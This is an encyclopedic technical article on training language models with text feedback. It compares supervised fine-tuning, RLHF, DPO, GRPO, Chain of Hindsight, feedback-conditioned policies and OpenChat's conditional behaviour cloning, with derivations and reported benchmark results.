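# Language-based alignment: training language models on feedback written as text

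## Background: feedback as a number and feedback as text

Language-based alignment is a family of methods for training large language models on feedback written as text. Alignment here means making a model behave as its users and developers intend. The feedback may come from a person who picks the better of two answers or comments on one, or from a program that prints an error message. The dominant training methods convert such judgements into a number and adjust the model to raise it. Language-based methods instead put the judgement into the training text, as a label in front of an answer, a few words between two answers, or a whole critique. Most of these methods date from 2023 or later.

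### Imitating good answers

A language model reads text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and assigns a probability to every possible next token. To write an answer, it draws a token according to those probabilities, appends it to the text and repeats. The model therefore assigns a probability to every possible response $y$ to a prompt $x$, equal to the product of the probabilities of the response's tokens. Researchers call this distribution over responses a *policy*, a term from reinforcement learning, and write it $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$, where $\theta$ stands for the model's adjustable parameters.

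The prompt "Why is the sky blue?" could get a poor answer, "It reflects the sea," or a good one, "Air scatters blue light more than red." In pretraining, the long first stage of training, a language model learns to predict the next token in a huge collection of text. It then gives some probability to both answers, because people have written both. Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *A Survey on Human Preference Learning for Large Language Models*, trace much undesirable output to false and toxic material in the pretraining text and to a possible lack of guidance on following a person's intentions.

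The simplest correction is *supervised fine-tuning* (SFT). Developers collect prompts with answers they approve of and train the model further to raise the probability of those answers, token by token. The quantity that training lowers is the cross-entropy,

$$L_{\text{SFT}} = -\sum_t \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}),$$

where $y_{<t}$ is the part of the answer before token $t$. A token to which the model already gave probability 0.9 adds about 0.1 to this sum, and one at 0.01 adds 4.6, so most of the correction falls on the tokens the model would have been unlikely to write.

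SFT cannot make good use of the poor answer. If the developers leave "It reflects the sea" out of the data, the model gets no direct signal that the answer is bad and may go on producing it. If they leave it in, the model imitates it. The second case is common because large collections of conversations mix excellent answers with mediocre ones. Wang, Cheng and colleagues (2023) object in *OpenChat* that SFT treats them all alike.

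### Maximising a score

*Reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF) does use the poor answers. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes the version that OpenAI used for its InstructGPT models. OpenAI began with SFT on about 13,000 prompts and then took three further steps.

First, about 40 contractors ranked answers to prompts, between four and nine at a time. Each ranking yielded a set of pairs with a winner $y_w$ and a loser $y_l$. The contractors agreed with each other about 73% of the time, so the data was noisy even before training.

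The next step was a *reward model*: a language model whose final layer gives a single number $r(x, y)$ for a prompt and a response. Its training rests on an assumption about how scores relate to choices, the Bradley–Terry model:

$$P(y_w \succ y_l \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x, y_w) - r(x, y_l)\big),$$

where $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Equal scores mean even odds, and a lead of one point means that a rater should prefer the higher-scoring answer about 73% of the time. Only differences count. Adding the same constant to the score of every answer to a prompt changes nothing.

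Last came the reinforcement learning. The model answers prompts, the reward model scores the answers, and an algorithm, here proximal policy optimization (PPO), shifts the policy towards

$$\max_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta}\big[r(x, y)\big] - \beta\, \text{KL}\big(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}\big).$$

The subtracted term is the *KL penalty*. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, $\text{KL}(p \,\|\, q) = \sum_i p(i) \log \frac{p(i)}{q(i)}$, is zero when two distributions agree and grows as the first puts probability where the second puts little. Here it penalizes the policy for moving away from the *reference policy* $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, which is the model after SFT, and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. Without it, the policy can drift into unusual text that the reward model overrates. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) gives the same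 reason for the term and adds that it keeps the answers varied. The recipe worked well enough to become standard. Raters preferred the answers of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the original GPT-3 with 175 billion.

Two later methods serve throughout as points of comparison. *Direct preference optimisation* (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced, removes the separate reward model. They showed that the best policy for the objective above determines the reward up to a constant for each prompt, so one can substitute the policy for the reward and train on the pairs directly. Let $g(y)$ be the logarithm of the ratio between the probability that the policy gives to response $y$ and the probability that the reference policy gives to it. The loss for a pair is then

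$$L_{\text{DPO}} = -\log \sigma\big(\beta\,[g(y_w) - g(y_l)]\big).$$

Training pushes the winner up relative to the loser, and pushes hardest on the pairs that the current model orders wrongly.

*Group relative policy optimization* (GRPO), from *DeepSeekMath* (2024), keeps the reward but drops the extra network that PPO uses to estimate how well an answer is likely to score. It samples a group of answers to the same prompt (64 in the original experiments) and gives each an *advantage*, $A_i = (r_i - \text{mean}(r))/\text{std}(r)$, where $r_i$ is the answer's reward. Training then makes answers that score above the group's average more likely and those below it less likely. When every answer earns the same reward, the advantages are zero and the model learns nothing from that prompt.

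Below, reward-based tuning means any training that raises a numerical score, including PPO and GRPO, and preference optimisation means training directly on preference pairs, as in DPO. The methods also differ in where their responses come from. *Offline* training uses a fixed set of responses gathered beforehand, as SFT and DPO do in their basic forms. *On-policy* training samples new responses from the current model throughout training, as RLHF with PPO does, so the feedback concerns mistakes the model makes now. This takes more work, because a person or an automated judge has to assess each new batch.

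Suppose a reviewer reads "It reflects the sea" and writes, "The sea is not the cause. Say what air does to sunlight." None of the methods above can use that comment. RLHF and DPO would record only that the answer about air was preferred to the answer about the sea, and GRPO would record only a low score. In its usual form, GRPO also applies that score evenly across the answer, so the harmless word "It" gets the same penalty as "sea". Jiang and colleagues note that a ranking also leaves out how strongly the rater preferred the winner, and why.

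### One comment, four training texts

Language-based methods differ mainly in the text they build from such material. The table shows four designs for the sky example, with slightly simplified wording. The model trains on the tokens in bold, and the rest is context.

| Design | Training text |
|---|---|
| Quality label, good answer | Why is the sky blue? High-quality answer: **Air scatters blue light more than red.** |
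| Quality label, poor answer | Why is the sky blue? Low-quality answer: **It reflects the sea.** |
| Both answers in one sequence | Why is the sky blue? Bad: **It reflects the sea.** Good: **Air scatters blue light more than red.** |
| Revised answer | Why is the sky blue? **The air scatters sunlight, and it scatters blue more than red.** |
| Comment shown to a teacher: what the student reads | Why is the sky blue? **It reflects the sea.** |
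| Comment shown to a teacher: what the teacher reads | Why is the sky blue? Feedback on an earlier attempt: The sea is not the cause. Say what air does to sunlight. Answer correctly. It reflects the sea. |

The design with quality labels is called *conditional behaviour cloning*, and OpenChat is its best-known example among chat models. Training raises the probability of both good and poor answers, but each only when its own label is present. When the model is in use, the developers always supply the label for high quality. Such a label is a *condition*, meaning text that tells the model what quality or feedback a response has received or should receive. In *Language Models Can Learn from Verbal Feedback Without Scalar Rewards*, Luo, Liu and colleagues (2025) use a reviewer's entire comment as the condition. They put it before the prompt and train the model to produce the answer that drew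 the comment. They call the result a *feedback-conditional policy* (FCP), and when they use it, they ask for an answer that would earn praise.

*Chain of Hindsight Aligns Language Models with Feedback* (Liu, Sferrazza and Abbeel, 2023) puts both answers into one sequence, a method called *Chain of Hindsight* (CoH). The model sees the poor answer while it learns to predict the good one, so it could in principle learn what separates them. The words "Bad" and "Good" guide the prediction, but the model isn't trained to predict them. When the trained model is used, the prompt ends in "Good:".

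In the revision design, a person or a model uses the comment to rewrite the poor answer before training starts, and the rewritten answer becomes an ordinary SFT target. *Training Language Models with Language Feedback at Scale* (2023) uses this method and calls it imitation learning from language feedback. Its final training examples include neither the draft nor the comment, and the model needs no special condition at inference. Other versions keep the draft and the comment in the context, which trains the model to revise as well as to answer.

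In the teacher design, the student and the teacher are the same model under two prompts. The student writes "It reflects the sea" without seeing any comment. The teacher then processes the same tokens with the comment in its prompt, and gives probabilities for the next token at each position. Training moves the student's probabilities towards the teacher's, rather than making the student copy the bold answer in the table. Ideally, the teacher gives "reflects" a lower probability after "It" than the student did, so training lowers the student's probability for that word. *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation* (Hübotter, Lübeck and colleagues, 2026) calls the model in the teacher role a *self-teacher*. No one has to write a better answer, but the method depends on the model understanding the comment.

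### Where the grouping comes from

Language-based alignment got its name from a survey. *Aligning Large Language Models with Human* (Wang, Zhong and colleagues, 2023) divides training on human preferences into online methods, mainly RLHF, and offline methods, which it splits into "ranking-based" and "language-based". Ranking-based methods, such as DPO, build the ranking of answers into the loss function. Language-based methods express the preference in words and train with SFT; the survey includes conditional behaviour cloning, CoH and training on revisions in this group. The rationale for language-based methods is that reinforcement learning is hard to optimise and language models already handle text well.

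A year later Jiang and colleagues drew a narrower category, preference-conditioned fine-tuning, which covers OpenChat and CoH. Their formula for it is the SFT objective with one addition, a condition $c$:

$$\max_\theta \sum_j \log \pi_\theta(y_j \mid x_j, c_j).$$

Neither scheme quite fits the newest work. The FCP has a second training stage that samples from the current model, and the self-teacher method is on-policy throughout, so "offline" no longer describes the whole family.

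*The Rise of Verbal Reinforcement Learning* (Tayal, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) surveys a wider field and groups methods by whether language enters when the task is defined, when the model is used, or when it is trained. It then places only the training methods on a "compression spectrum", ordered by how much of the feedback's wording they keep. Methods that condition on full critiques, including the FCP, are at one end. Methods that use a judgement only to filter training examples come next, followed by those that reduce it to a score for each reasoning step. InstructGPT and DPO are at the other end, as they reduce a verbal judgement to a single scalar.

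The two surveys disagree about the simplest methods. A label such as "High-quality answer" is made of words, so it counts among the language-based methods of 2023. But it carries no more information than a score with two values, and it belongs near the compressed end of a scale based on how much of the feedback's wording survives. The same applies to CoH as Liu and colleagues tested it. Their method allows free-form comments in theory, but their experiments used fixed phrases filled in from the raters' choices.

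This matters for the reasons researchers give for preferring text, which are still claims to be tested. One is simplicity. CoH keeps the training objective of pretraining, and Wang, Cheng and colleagues stress that OpenChat needs neither reinforcement learning nor human preference labels. Both methods are clearly simpler than PPO, but their advantage over DPO is much smaller, because DPO also needs no reward model and no sampling during training. DPO does require pairs of answers, whereas OpenChat only needs to know which source each answer came from.

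Another claimed advantage of text feedback is that models can learn from bad answers. This is an advantage over plain SFT, but RLHF and DPO also learn from bad answers, as Liu and colleagues acknowledge for RLHF. It is still an open question whether a model learns more from a labeled bad answer than from a loss that makes the bad answer less likely.

The argument most specific to text is that it loses less information than a number does. Luo and colleagues give the example of two comments, one calling an answer correct but wordy and the other calling an answer concise but full of typing errors, that might both be converted to a reward of 0.8. Hübotter and colleagues argue something similar about programming, where an error message can show what went wrong but a failed test shows only that something did. The argument is plausible, but it applies only to methods that keep the comment as text,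 and a fair test has to use the same feedback throughout and vary whether the model receives its wording. Tayal and colleagues find no formal guarantees in the field so far, and consider it unclear when verbal feedback improves the final policy or reduces the number of examples needed to reach it.

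## What a model learns from labelled text, compared with maximising a reward

In the simplest case, where each label takes one of two values, training a model to imitate labelled answers can produce exactly the same policy as training it to maximise a reward. When the policies are the same, any advantage of text feedback must come from easier training or from the extra information in longer comments.

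### What the label does to the probabilities

Suppose a source of answers gives response $y$ to prompt $x$ with probability $p_0(y \mid x)$, and a rater then labels each answer "good" or "bad". Raters are not fully consistent, so each answer has some chance $q(y) = p(\text{good} \mid x, y)$ of getting the better label. The model trains with the SFT loss on the answer tokens and has the prompt and the label in its context. With unlimited data, its average loss for one prompt and one label $c$ is

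$$-\sum_y p(y \mid x, c)\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x, c) = H + \text{KL}\big(p(\cdot \mid x, c)\,\|\,\pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x, c)\big).$$

Here $H$ is the entropy of the answers that carry the label, a measure of their variety that training cannot change. The loss is therefore lowest when the divergence is zero and the model reproduces $p(y \mid x, c)$, the distribution of answers that really received label $c$. Bayes' rule gives that distribution:

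$$p(y \mid x, \text{good}) = \frac{p_0(y \mid x)\,q(y)}{\sum_{y'} p_0(y' \mid x)\,q(y')}.$$

The trained model multiplies each answer's original probability by its chance of being labelled "good", then rescales the results to add up to 1.

Suppose a prompt has three possible answers. Answer A is common and usually poor, and C is rare and usually good. Multiplying each answer's probability by its chance of being labelled "good" gives $0.6 \times 0.2 = 0.12$ for A, 0.15 for B and 0.09 for C. These products sum to 0.36, the share of answers labelled "good" before training. Dividing each product by 0.36 gives the policy conditioned on "good".

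| | A | B | C | Share of good labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of a "good" label | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.9 | |
| Original probabilities | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.36 |
| Condition "good", one round | 0.333 | 0.417 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| Condition "good", two rounds | 0.133 | 0.417 | 0.45 | 0.64 |
| Condition "good", unlimited rounds | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.90 |
| Condition "bad", one round | 0.75 | 0.234 | 0.016 | 0.28 |

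One round raises the share of good labels from 0.36 to 0.50, but A still accounts for a third of the answers. The new share is $\mathbb{E}[q] + \text{Var}(q)/\mathbb{E}[q]$, with the average and variance taken over the original answers, which here gives $0.36 + 0.0504/0.36$. If all answers are equally likely to earn the label, conditioning doesn't raise the share. If an automatic checker passes every correct answer and fails every wrong one, a single round moves all the probability to correct answers.

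*Success Conditioning as Policy Improvement* (2026) proves a more general result for decisions in several steps. Conditioning on success gives, to a first approximation, the largest improvement among policies within a certain distance of the old one. That distance depends on how much the choice of action affects success in the data. A developer who uses RLHF can allow a larger change by weakening the KL penalty, but a single round of training on two-valued labels has no equivalent setting.

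The last row of the table describes a by-product of the same training. The model learns the distribution of bad answers as faithfully as that of good ones. Luo and colleagues measured this in their feedback-conditional policy, which solved 68.5% of a set of mathematics problems when conditioned on a fully positive comment and 17.1% when conditioned on a fully negative one, against 63.8% for the base model. The poor answers in the training data evidently did not harm performance under the positive comment, but anyone who can write the condition can also get the model to imitate bad work competently.

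The formula starts from $p_0$, the source of the training answers, which need not be the model being trained. OpenChat's answers came from GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 and were labelled by source, so conditioning on the GPT-4 label ideally produces answers distributed like GPT-4's. Wang and colleagues also give GPT-4 examples a higher reward, and derive an optimal policy proportional to each source's distribution times $\exp(r/\beta)$. But every answer from one source has the same reward, so this factor cancels when the probabilities are rescaled, and in the ideal case the reward has no effect. In practice it can still help, because it gives the GPT-4 examples more weight when an imperfect model is fitted to both sets.

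### The reward that leads to the same policy

Reward maximisation with a KL penalty also has a best policy that one can write down. Let $p_0$ now be the reference policy, and define

$$p^*(y) = \frac{1}{Z}\,p_0(y)\exp\big(r(y)/\beta\big), \qquad Z = \sum_y p_0(y)\exp\big(r(y)/\beta\big),$$

leaving out the prompt for brevity. Taking logarithms gives $r(y) = \beta\,[\log p^*(y) - \log p_0(y) + \log Z]$. Put this into the objective, and the terms in $\log p_0$ cancel:

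$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}[r(y)] - \beta\,\text{KL}(\pi\,\|\,p_0) = -\beta\,\text{KL}(\pi\,\|\,p^*) + \beta\log Z.$$

The final term does not depend on $\pi$, and the divergence reaches its minimum, zero, when $\pi = p^*$, so the best policy is $p^*$. If the reward is $r(y) = \log q(y)$ and $\beta = 1$, then $\exp(r/\beta) = q(y)$, and $p^*$ is the policy that Bayes' rule gave for the label "good".

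Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, consider this the right way to understand RLHF in general. In their view, the reference policy is a prior belief about what text to produce, the reward is evidence, and the tuned model is the updated belief. Their derivation uses a yes-or-no event with probability $\exp(r)$, so the reward cannot be above zero. One of their examples is a reward equal to the log probability that a text is inoffensive. Luo and colleagues apply the same argument to written feedback. For a positive comment $c^+$, the reward is $\log p(c^+ \mid x, y)$, the log probability that the answer would receive that comment.

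Ordinary reward-based tuning usually has no logarithm in its reward. If the reward is 1 for a good label and 0 for a bad one, an answer's expected reward is $q(y)$ itself. With $\beta = 1$, the best policy is then about 0.50, 0.34 and 0.17 for A, B and C, with a good share of only 0.42. No value of $\beta$ makes it match the conditioned policy exactly. A logarithmic reward values a rise from 0.01 to 0.02 as much as a rise from 0.45 to 0.9, so it penalises answers that almost always fail especially heavily. The equivalence holds only for this logarithmic reward, so conditioning on a label cannot generally replace maximising a reward model's score.

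Conditioning on text does not fully avoid the limits of a numerical reward. The FCP never computes a score during training, but once a developer has chosen a comment as the condition, the ideal policy depends only on how likely the reference policy was to give each answer and how likely that answer is to draw the comment. The second probability is one number per answer, just like a reward. Text does give the developer a choice of targets after training, because one trained model contains a separate target for every comment in its training data, whereas reward-based tuning fixes one target in advance.

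A model conditioned on a comment learns to produce answers typical of that comment, which may not be the best answers. Suppose reviewers write "Correct and clear" about a plain solution 60% of the time, but about an outstanding one only 20% of the time, because they usually write something warmer. Conditioning on "Correct and clear" then triples the odds of the plain solution relative to the outstanding one.

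### Repeated rounds and a weaker penalty

Developers can sample new answers from the policy conditioned on "good", have them labelled, and train again. The second stage of the FCP works roughly this way. Each round multiplies the probabilities by $q$ once more, so after $k$ rounds they are proportional to $p_0(y)\,q(y)^k$. This is also the optimum for the reward $\log q$ with $\beta = 1/k$. The equivalent $\beta$ falls with each round because each round holds the policy close to the previous one, so the original model's influence fades.

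Brun and Sun (2026), in *On the Convergence of Success Conditioning for Policy Optimization*, prove that repeated rounds converge to the best policy that uses only actions the initial policy takes. For problems with a single decision, such as choosing a whole answer, the number of rounds needed grows only with the logarithm of the precision required. In the three-answer example, their theorem guarantees a good share within 0.01 of the maximum after 12 rounds, though direct calculation shows that nine are enough. Progress can be much slower when the second-best answer is nearly as good as the best. Štrupl, Faccio and colleagues (2021), in *Reward-Weighted Regression Converges to a Global Optimum*, had already proved convergence for an equivalent update, for policies that can take any form. Neither proof covers a neural network, which has to use one set of parameters for all its prompts.

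In the limit as $\beta$ approaches 0, only C remains. Korbak and colleagues call this distribution collapse, and regard it as a flaw of plain reward maximisation even when the reward is perfect. A model should be able to give more than one answer, and its spread of probabilities also indicates how uncertain it is. They point out that reward maximisation degenerates without a KL penalty, while other methods that fit a target distribution work well without using reinforcement learning. They conclude that RLHF succeeds because it fits a target distribution, not because it maximises reward.

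A model trained to imitate a target distribution can still lose variety, because the target itself can be narrow. *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* (GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues, 2025) shows that common settings, such as a very small $\beta$, put nearly all of the target's probability in one place. With $\beta = 0.001$, a lead of 0.01 in reward multiplies an answer's odds by about 22,000. Equal rewards do not restore variety either, because if the reference policy prefers one of two equally good answers nine to one, the optimal policy keeps that ratio at every $\beta$. Both effects carry over to repeated training on labels.

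Suppose there is also an answer D that every rater would call good but that the reference policy never gives. Its probability starts at zero, and each round only multiplies that probability, so no number of rounds can raise it. The KL-penalised optimum also gives D zero probability. Actual language models give nearly every string of tokens some tiny probability, and training on other prompts may raise it, so D is not strictly impossible. But if its probability is one in a million, a developer who samples a few answers per prompt will almost certainly never see or label it. Written revisions can get around this, because a person or a stronger model can put D into the data directly.

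### Two directions of fit

Two methods with the same target can still end up with different policies, because a model of limited capacity may not be able to match the target. The KL divergence is not symmetric, and its two directions penalise different errors:

$$\text{forward: } \text{KL}(p^*\,\|\,\pi_\theta), \qquad \text{reverse: } \text{KL}(\pi_\theta\,\|\,p^*).$$

Supervised training minimises the forward divergence, as the formula for the SFT loss above shows. Its examples come from the target, and the loss measures how much probability the model gives to each one. *On Reinforcement Learning and Distribution Matching for Fine-Tuning Language Models* (Korbak, Dymetman and colleagues, 2022) proves that reinforcement learning with a KL penalty minimises the reverse divergence, which measures how well samples drawn from the model fit the target.

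A simple model that chooses a city and a country independently shows the difference. The prompt is "Name a capital and its country," and the target gives "Paris, France" half the time and "Rome, Italy" the other half. The forward divergence is infinite if the model never gives one of the two correct answers, so the model minimises it by choosing each city and each country half the time. Half of its output is then wrong, such as "Paris, Italy". The reverse divergence is infinite if the model ever gives an answer that the target never gives, so the model minimises it by always saying "Paris, France" or always saying "Rome, Italy". All of its output is then correct, but it never gives the other correct answer. Researchers call the first tendency mode covering and the second mode seeking, where a mode is a peak of the distribution.

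Real models can connect a city with its country, and the tendencies are less reliable outside such examples. *Entropy Controllable Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) shows a single bell curve that spreads over both peaks of its target even though the fit minimises the reverse divergence. In *Retaining by Doing*, Chen, Razin and colleagues (2025) simulated a policy that already covers one peak, representing old knowledge, and has to learn another. A policy with a single peak lost 0.64 of its overlap with the old peak under the forward divergence and 0.70 under the reverse. With two peaks, the reverse divergence preserved more, leaving the old peak largely intact, while the forward divergence lost 0.12 of the overlap.

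The second version is arguably closer to a language model. It agrees with Chen and colleagues' results in real models of up to 8 billion parameters, where GRPO damaged other skills less than SFT did. Removing GRPO's explicit KL penalty made little difference in most of their tests, but generating fresh SFT data from the current model at the start of each pass over the prompts substantially reduced the damage from SFT. So where the answers come from seems to matter more than whether the method is called supervised or reinforcement learning, which favours the on-policy versions of language-based training.

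Luo and colleagues use the forward direction because it needs only examples of answers and the comments on them. The reverse direction requires the value of $\log p(c^+ \mid x, y)$, and nobody can calculate the probability that a human reviewer would write a particular comment.

### Where the equivalence breaks

The derivations describe the result of perfect training. Real reinforcement learning often stops well before its optimum, so *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) treats the Bayesian result as suggestive of what happens in practice, not as a description of it. Supervised training on labels also falls short of perfect training, in different ways.

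One problem is a shortage of data. In the three-answer example, a developer who collects ten answers has a 39% chance of getting no C with a "good" label. A model that fitted those ten examples perfectly would then never give C under the condition "good", although the formula gives C a probability of one quarter. Real training sets often hold only a few answers per prompt, so the model must rely on what it learned from other prompts, and Bayes' rule doesn't guarantee that this will give the right probabilities. Selecting which answers receive feedback causes a related problem. Luo and colleagues sampled eight answers to each prompt but collected feedback on just one correct and one incorrect answer, so the distribution of their training data differed slightly from that of the reference policy.

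The model may also ignore the label. It then learns the average of the good and bad distributions, which is $p_0$, and asking for a good answer has no effect. Using the label lowers the loss only a little, from an average of 0.90 to 0.79 per answer in the example. A two-valued label can lower the average loss by at most $\log 2 \approx 0.69$ per answer, however long the answer is. Over 500 tokens, that is about 0.0014 per token, far less than one unlikely token adds to the loss. A detailed comment can carry more information about the answer and so lower the loss further, which is an argument for text over labels.

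Models do not necessarily follow such conditions without training. Luo and colleagues gave an ordinary instruction-tuned model the same comments and asked it for answers that would receive them. It scored 76.2% with the positive comment and 77.4% with the negative one.

When raters are noisy, the two methods are still formally equivalent because both aim at the same noisy label, but that label tracks quality less closely. Korbak and colleagues cite one data set in which annotators agreed with one another 68% of the time, and another in which they agreed with the researchers 63% of the time. If raters in the example flip a fifth of all labels at random, the chances of a "good" label become 0.32, 0.5 and 0.74, and one round raises the true share of good answers to 0.43 instead of 0.50. Further rounds still lead to C, but more slowly.

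A consistent bias is worse. Suppose B sounds so authoritative that raters call it good 95% of the time, though it deserves the label only half the time. The true share of good answers rises to about 0.58 after four rounds, then falls back towards 0.50 as B replaces the other answers, while the share labelled "good" keeps rising towards 0.95. Maximising the logarithmic reward on the same labels, with an ever weaker KL penalty, would follow the same path.

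## Conditional behaviour cloning: a quality label before each answer

OpenChat, which a team mainly from Tsinghua University released in 2023, is the main test of quality labels in chat models. In the developers' own experiments, the labels improved the model far more than any other part of the method. But OpenChat's labels identify which model wrote each answer, not how anyone judged its quality.

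### From game scores to chat labels

The idea comes from offline reinforcement learning, where a program learns from a fixed record of past behaviour, such as old game logs, and cannot try new actions. Imitating the whole record would copy its mistakes, so Chen, Lu and colleagues (2021), in *Decision Transformer*, added the *return-to-go*, the sum of the rewards still to come in that episode, before every state and action. They then trained a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, to predict the action. To run the trained model, a user enters a high target return, and the program subtracts each reward from it as the episode proceeds. Emmons, Eysenbach and colleagues (2021), in *RvS*, short for reinforcement learning via supervised learning, found that a plain two-layer network did about as well when they conditioned it on average future reward or on a goal, provided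 that they tuned its size and regularisation carefully. Nguyen, Zheng and Grover (2022), in *Reliable Conditioning of Behavioral Cloning for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, treated both methods as forms of conditional behavioural cloning and tried to repair a weakness of RvS, whose performance can fall sharply when the target is above every return in the data.

Emmons and colleagues were using the term "conditional behavior cloning" by May 2022. The survey that gave language-based alignment its name traces the term to Nguyen and colleagues, who used it five months later. Wang and colleagues adopted it for a version of OpenChat that they released in July 2023, before they had published any derivation from reinforcement learning. Chat transcripts have no score, so Wang and colleagues needed a substitute for the return.

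### How OpenChat builds its training text

The data came from ShareGPT, a site where people posted their conversations with OpenAI's chatbots. Of about 70,000 conversations, roughly 6,000 had answers from GPT-4 and 64,000 from the weaker GPT-3.5. No one rated the individual answers for training. To check the assumption that GPT-4's answers were better, Wang and colleagues had GPT-4 score 128 random conversations from each source from 1 to 10. The GPT-4 conversations scored higher overall.

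Wang and colleagues then wrote the source of each conversation into the speakers' names. In a GPT-4 conversation, the user becomes "GPT4 User" and the chatbot "GPT4 Assistant". In the others, they become "GPT3 User" and "GPT3 Assistant". Labelling only the chatbot's turns worked about as well, but a single label at the start did much worse. They suspect that the opening text loses its influence as a conversation gets longer, so they repeat the label at every turn.

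Training is SFT with one change. Wang and colleagues fine-tuned the 13-billion-parameter version of Llama 2, an open model from Meta, for five passes over the data. They multiplied the loss by 1 for GPT-4 conversations and by 0.1 for GPT-3.5 conversations. When the model is in use, every prompt carries the GPT-4 label.

In *Hello, can you elaborate on these conditional behavior cloning*, a discussion on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, teknium asked what the method was. A developer answered that "we simply use different prompts" and that without them the model might do no better than Vicuna, an earlier chat model trained on ShareGPT with plain SFT.

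### What the reward contributes

The paper that followed in September 2023 presents the same procedure as a form of reinforcement learning, *conditioned reinforcement learning fine-tuning* (C-RLFT). Its objective is

$$J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta}\big[r_c(x, y)\big] - \beta\,\text{KL}\big(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_c\big).$$

Here $c$ is the label, and $\pi_c(y \mid x, c)$ is the distribution of answers that carry that label in the data. The reward $r_c$ is 1 for a GPT-4 answer and some smaller number $\alpha$ for a GPT-3.5 answer. In RLHF the reference policy is the model before reinforcement learning, but here it is $\pi_c$, the source of the data. Wang and colleagues give two reasons for this choice. Open base models often wrote worse answers than even GPT-3.5 did, so there is little reason to stay close to them, and $\pi_c$ also contains information about which source each answer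 came from.

As with any reward and KL penalty, the best policy is proportional to $\pi_c(y \mid x, c)\exp(r_c/\beta)$. Wang and colleagues fit the model to this target by minimising the forward divergence, and arrive at

$$\max_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x, y, c)}\Big[\exp\big(r_c(x,y)/\beta\big)\,\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x, c)\Big],$$

where the average runs over the training data. This is *reward-weighted regression*, which means SFT with each example's loss multiplied by a factor that grows with its reward. Unlike RLHF with PPO, it does not have to keep the original model in memory to compute a KL penalty.

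As in the previous section, the reward cancels from the best policy, because every answer with the same label earns the same reward:

$$\pi^*(y \mid x, c) = \frac{\pi_c(y \mid x, c)\,e^{r_c/\beta}}{\sum_{y'} \pi_c(y' \mid x, c)\,e^{r_c/\beta}} = \pi_c(y \mid x, c).$$

The values of $\alpha$ and $\beta$ therefore make no difference to the target.

An exact calculation would remove the weights from the training loss as well. The step to reward-weighted regression leaves out the denominator above, which equals $e^{r_c/\beta}$. With the denominator included, every example's weight is $e^{r_c/\beta}/e^{r_c/\beta} = 1$, and the loss is ordinary SFT on labelled text. The weight of 0.1 is therefore a practical choice that the theory does not require.

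It is easy to translate the weight back into the theory's terms. GPT-3.5 answers get a tenth of the weight when $e^{(\alpha - 1)/\beta} = 0.1$, or

$$\frac{1 - \alpha}{\beta} = \ln 10 \approx 2.30.$$

A reward of $\alpha = 0.77$ with $\beta = 0.1$ satisfies this, and so does $\alpha = -1.30$ with $\beta = 1$. Wang and colleagues set the weights directly, so they did not have to choose between such pairs.

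The weights do affect a real model, because the two labels share its parameters. Counted by conversation, GPT-4's answers make up about 9% of the unweighted loss. Weighting GPT-3.5's conversations by 0.1 makes them equivalent to 6,400 conversations, compared with 6,000 from GPT-4, so GPT-4's share rises to about 48%. A developer could get much the same effect by showing the model each GPT-4 conversation ten times as often.

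Earlier work offers better reasons for such balancing than the C-RLFT objective does. Emmons and colleagues point out that a conditional policy has to represent poor behaviour as well as good, which requires a larger network, and conjecture that extra weight on the better data helps a small network fit that data. Nguyen and colleagues weighted their data because users ask for high returns, but most episodes in a typical data set have low ones. Their method, which combines this weighting with a regulariser, improved RvS by 18% and the Decision Transformer by 8% on simulated walking and running tasks.

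### What the experiments found

Wang and colleagues removed the labels and the weights in turn and compared the results on three chat benchmarks. In each, a language model judges the tested model's answers against those of a fixed opponent, and a tie counts as half a win. The opponent is GPT-3.5 Turbo on two of the benchmarks and text-davinci-003, an older OpenAI model, on the third, AlpacaEval. The table gives win rates in percent.

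| Training | AlpacaEval | MT-bench | Vicuna-bench | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labels and weights (full method) | 89.5 | 57.5 | 85.0 | 77.3 |
| Labels without weights | 89.1 | 52.8 | 80.0 | 74.0 |
| Weights without labels | 79.1 | 38.1 | 64.4 | 60.5 |
| Plain SFT, all conversations | 78.6 | 33.1 | 46.3 | 52.7 |
| Plain SFT, GPT-4 only | 85.8 | 33.4 | 84.4 | 64.5 |
| Plain SFT, GPT-3.5 only | 76.5 | 16.9 | 35.0 | 42.8 |

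Labels alone raised plain SFT's average by 21 points, and weights alone raised it by 8. Adding weights to the labels gained only 3 more points. The corrected derivation predicts this kind of pattern. Without labels, the model learns a single mixture of both sources, and the weights change that target by raising GPT-4's share. When labels are used, the target under the GPT-4 label stays the same, so the weights can only improve the fit. The developer's guess about Vicuna was also close, since the version built on the same base model averaged 54.4, compared with 52.7 for plain SFT.

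Some of the 3-point gain may be chance. The weights added only 0.4 points on AlpacaEval, which has 805 prompts, so most of the gain came from the other two benchmarks. MT-bench has only 80 questions, and a win rate near 50% over 80 independent comparisons has a standard error of about 5.6 points. Wang and colleagues also published their July 2023 model, which used the older LLaMA as its base, with and without weights. The weights raised that model's average over the same three benchmarks from 71.2 to 72.5, but lowered its Vicuna-bench score by about a point.

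The model trained only on GPT-4 conversations is the most important comparison for judging whether training on poor answers helps, because ideally both it and the labelled model would end up answering like GPT-4. It averaged 64.5, against 74.0 for the model trained with labels but without weights. The three scores in its row average 67.9, so at least one published figure is wrong, but the labelled model scores higher either way. The gap is widest on MT-bench, whose questions run over several turns.

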